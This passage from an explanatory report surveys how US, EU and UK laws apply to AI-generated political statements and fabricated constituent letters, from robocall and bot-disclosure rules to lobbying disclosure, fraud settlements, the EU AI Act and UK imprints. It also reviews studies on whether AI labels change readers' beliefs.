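Less than three weeks after the calls that imitated President Biden in January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone, and the message has to identify who is responsible for it. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the rule knowingly. A caller who used an AI voice to read a party statement to 10,000 mobile phones without consent could therefore owe $5 million. The rule doesn't apply to the same statement published on a website.

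The consultant behind the Biden calls was fined $6 million for making them appear to come from another person's number.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies to text. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A bot that clearly discloses what it is is lawful. The law defines a bot as an account run almost entirely without a person, so it doesn't cover someone who copies a chatbot's words into their own account. Where the law applies, the bot only has to disclose that it is automated, so readers could still believe that the party it imitates runs it.

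This law does not cover the letters either, because an organiser who wants a board to reject a rule is trying to influence the board's vote, not an election.

### The gap in lobbying law

Lobbyists have to report their clients and fees, but federal law does not require the same of someone who organises 20,000 letters. An earlier lobbying law came closer to requiring it. In 1954, in *United States v. Harriss*, the Supreme Court upheld that law and read it as covering pressure on Congress through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The Court thought Congress was entitled to know who was paying for such pressure.

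The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 and mainly covers lobbyists' own contacts with officials. Grassroots lobbying, or paying to get members of the public to press officials, doesn't trigger registration. The act also exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding. Some organisations may choose to report their spending under tax code definitions that include grassroots lobbying, but their reports give only a single total, which doesn't show how much they spent on letters.

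In 2007 a Senate bill would have made paid organisers of grassroots campaigns report their spending. The Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove that requirement. Opponents argued that it would burden citizens who only wanted to petition the government. Supporters replied that the paid organisers would have to report, not the people who wrote to Congress.

Some states require disclosure of grassroots lobbying. In Washington State, anyone who spends more than a set amount on presenting a programme to the public, mainly to influence legislation, must register as the sponsor of a grassroots lobbying campaign and report the spending. New York also treats paid grassroots campaigns as lobbying.

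These laws suit honest campaigns better than fabricated ones. An organiser who invents all 20,000 constituents, or takes their names from a stolen database, could argue that Washington's rule doesn't apply because the campaign never presents anything to the public. An organiser who does register has to disclose the spending, but doesn't have to prove that the people named on the letters agreed to them. An official who doubted the letters could still use the reports to find out whom to ask.

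### Fraud and impersonation

The largest penalties for fabricated comments so far have come from New York, under a general fraud law that lets the attorney general act against any business that repeatedly commits fraud or other illegal acts. Attorney General Letitia James used it to settle with six companies over the net neutrality campaign and others like it, so she did not need a statute about public comments or AI.

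| Company | Year of settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | $3,700,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | 2021 | $150,000 |
| LCX Digital Media, Lead ID and Ifficient | 2023 | $615,000 in total |

The six firms paid about $5 million in total, and the broadband companies paid no fine. The firms' offence was faking consent, so the same law would apply if a language model had written the comments. Techdirt complained in 2023 that the penalties were tiny and that the announcement did not name the companies that had hired the firms.

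Federal criminal law could also apply. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and a comment filed under a false name may qualify. A false statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, so someone who filed false comments could argue that the names were immaterial because agencies say they don't count comments. For Congress, the offence covers only administrative matters and official investigations, so a fabricated letter to a senator about a bill would normally fall outside it.

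California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An email in a resident's name could well be impersonation, but a prosecutor would have to prove one of those purposes, and misleading a board about public opinion may not count as defrauding it. The offence also doesn't cover invented people. According to CleanTechnica, the officials who asked for an investigation of the air quality emails left open whether anyone had broken California law.

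### Bills prompted by the air quality case

In an opinion piece on ArcaMax, a former head of the California Air Resources Board argues that legislators should tighten the law on using people's names if it is too unclear for a prosecution. The piece recommends SB 1159, which would stop machines from counting as members of the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the bill would apply to the state's public records and open meetings laws. However, a human organiser who uses a resident's name would still count as a member of the public.

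The bill might be more useful against autonomous agents that flood a city with requests for records, a danger the California Senate Judiciary Committee also raises in its analysis. LegiPlex lists committee approvals in March and April 2026. The legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, so if the bill had not passed by then, a legislator would have to reintroduce it.

California enacted SB 1111 in 2026. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that it extends the state's false impersonation laws to some uses of "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or likeness. The extension would help a resident if someone cloned their voice to phone a board, but it would not cover a written email sent in their name, because the email doesn't reproduce their voice or likeness.

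The federal comment integrity bill, as introduced, would not require agencies to check consent either.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates political advertising whether or not AI produced it. Since October 10, 2025, paid political messages have had to carry a label that identifies them as political advertising and names the sponsor and the election or law they concern. A linked notice must give further details, including the amount paid. Sponsors and the companies that carry the ads can be fined up to 6% of their annual income or turnover.

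If an organiser paid to spread the fake party statement, the label would have to name the organiser, which would reveal that the party was not behind it. An impostor is unlikely to disclose this voluntarily, but the regulation also puts duties on the firms that prepare and publish the message. The regulation doesn't cover a private person's unpaid opinions, so an enthusiast's free post would probably be exempt. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU when the rules began to apply, which may lead campaigns to use more unpaid posts.

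Unlike American campaign law, the regulation might also cover the letters. Its definition includes paid messages, delivered by any means, that are designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process". On a literal reading, a firm hired to send 20,000 letters about a heating rule would have to label each one with its client's name. But the drafters clearly had advertisements to the public in mind, and no authority seems to have applied the rules to constituents' mail.

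The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI, which have applied since August 2, 2026. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. No disclosure is needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

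A firm that published the party statement unread would therefore have to label it. If an employee read it first and the firm took responsibility for it, the firm wouldn't have to label it, even though the statement would still be fake. The duty doesn't cover private letters to an official, because they don't inform the public.

The companies that build the models must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply.

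The United Kingdom relies on imprints, which are short notices of who is responsible for campaign material. Printed leaflets have long needed them, and digital material has needed them since November 2023. The imprint gives the name and address of the promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published the material, whether or not AI wrote it. All paid digital political ads need one. Unpaid posts need one only if they come from a party, a candidate, an elected politician or a registered campaigner. Publishing without a required imprint is an offence.

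Imprint rules would require an impostor who paid to promote the fake Labour or Conservative statement to put their own name on it, but not an unregistered impostor who posted it for free. The rules apply to material aimed at the public, so they don't cover letters to an MP.

The table summarises how the main laws apply to the two cases.

| Law | Latest known status | Statement in a party's voice | 20,000 fabricated letters |
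|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on misrepresenting a campaign | In force | Punishes a rival candidate or agent if the text is damaging | Not covered |
| California AB 2839 | Struck down in 2025 | Never covered text | Not covered |
| Minnesota deepfake law | In force, under challenge | Only if it seems to come from an individual, and perhaps not then | Not covered |
| Montana deepfake law | In force except against the plaintiffs | Mentions parties, but probably not plain text | Not covered |
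| US rule on AI voices in calls | In force | Only if an AI voice reads it in a call | Not covered |
| California bot law | In force | An automated account must disclose that it is a bot | Not covered |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | In force | Not covered | Largely not covered |
| Washington State grassroots lobbying law | In force | Not covered | The sponsor reports spending if it appealed to the public |
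| New York fraud law | In force | Possibly, if a business is behind it | Punishes firms that fake consent |
| EU political advertising regulation | Applied since October 2025 | Paid messages must name the sponsor | Possibly, if someone paid for them |
| EU AI Act | Transparency duties since August 2026 | Professional users must disclose AI text that nobody reviewed | Not covered |
| UK digital imprints | In force since November 2023 | Paid ads and campaigners' posts must name the promoter | Not covered |

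### Whether AI labels change what readers believe

Many of these laws are based on the assumption that a label will make readers more careful. Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy and told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was.

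In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Readers assumed the label meant that a machine had written the whole article without supervision.

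The two results don't necessarily conflict. A reader can judge an argument on its reasoning whoever wrote it, but has to trust the source of a headline. The fake party statement is like the headline, since its force comes from the party's name. But neither experiment tested a false claim about who was speaking, and an AI label wouldn't correct one. A reader who saw "AI-generated" under a fake statement from the Greens might reasonably conclude that the Greens had used a chatbot, so a label saying that the party did not write the statement would be far more informative.

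Labelling letters as written with a chatbot could do harm. If officials trust labelled letters less, as readers trusted labelled headlines less, constituents who admit to using a chatbot will lose influence. Organisers who lie about the names on letters will presumably also lie about the software.

Content can also lose its label when people share it. Kohls labeled his Harris video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one, and Franson then shared Musk's version with her followers.
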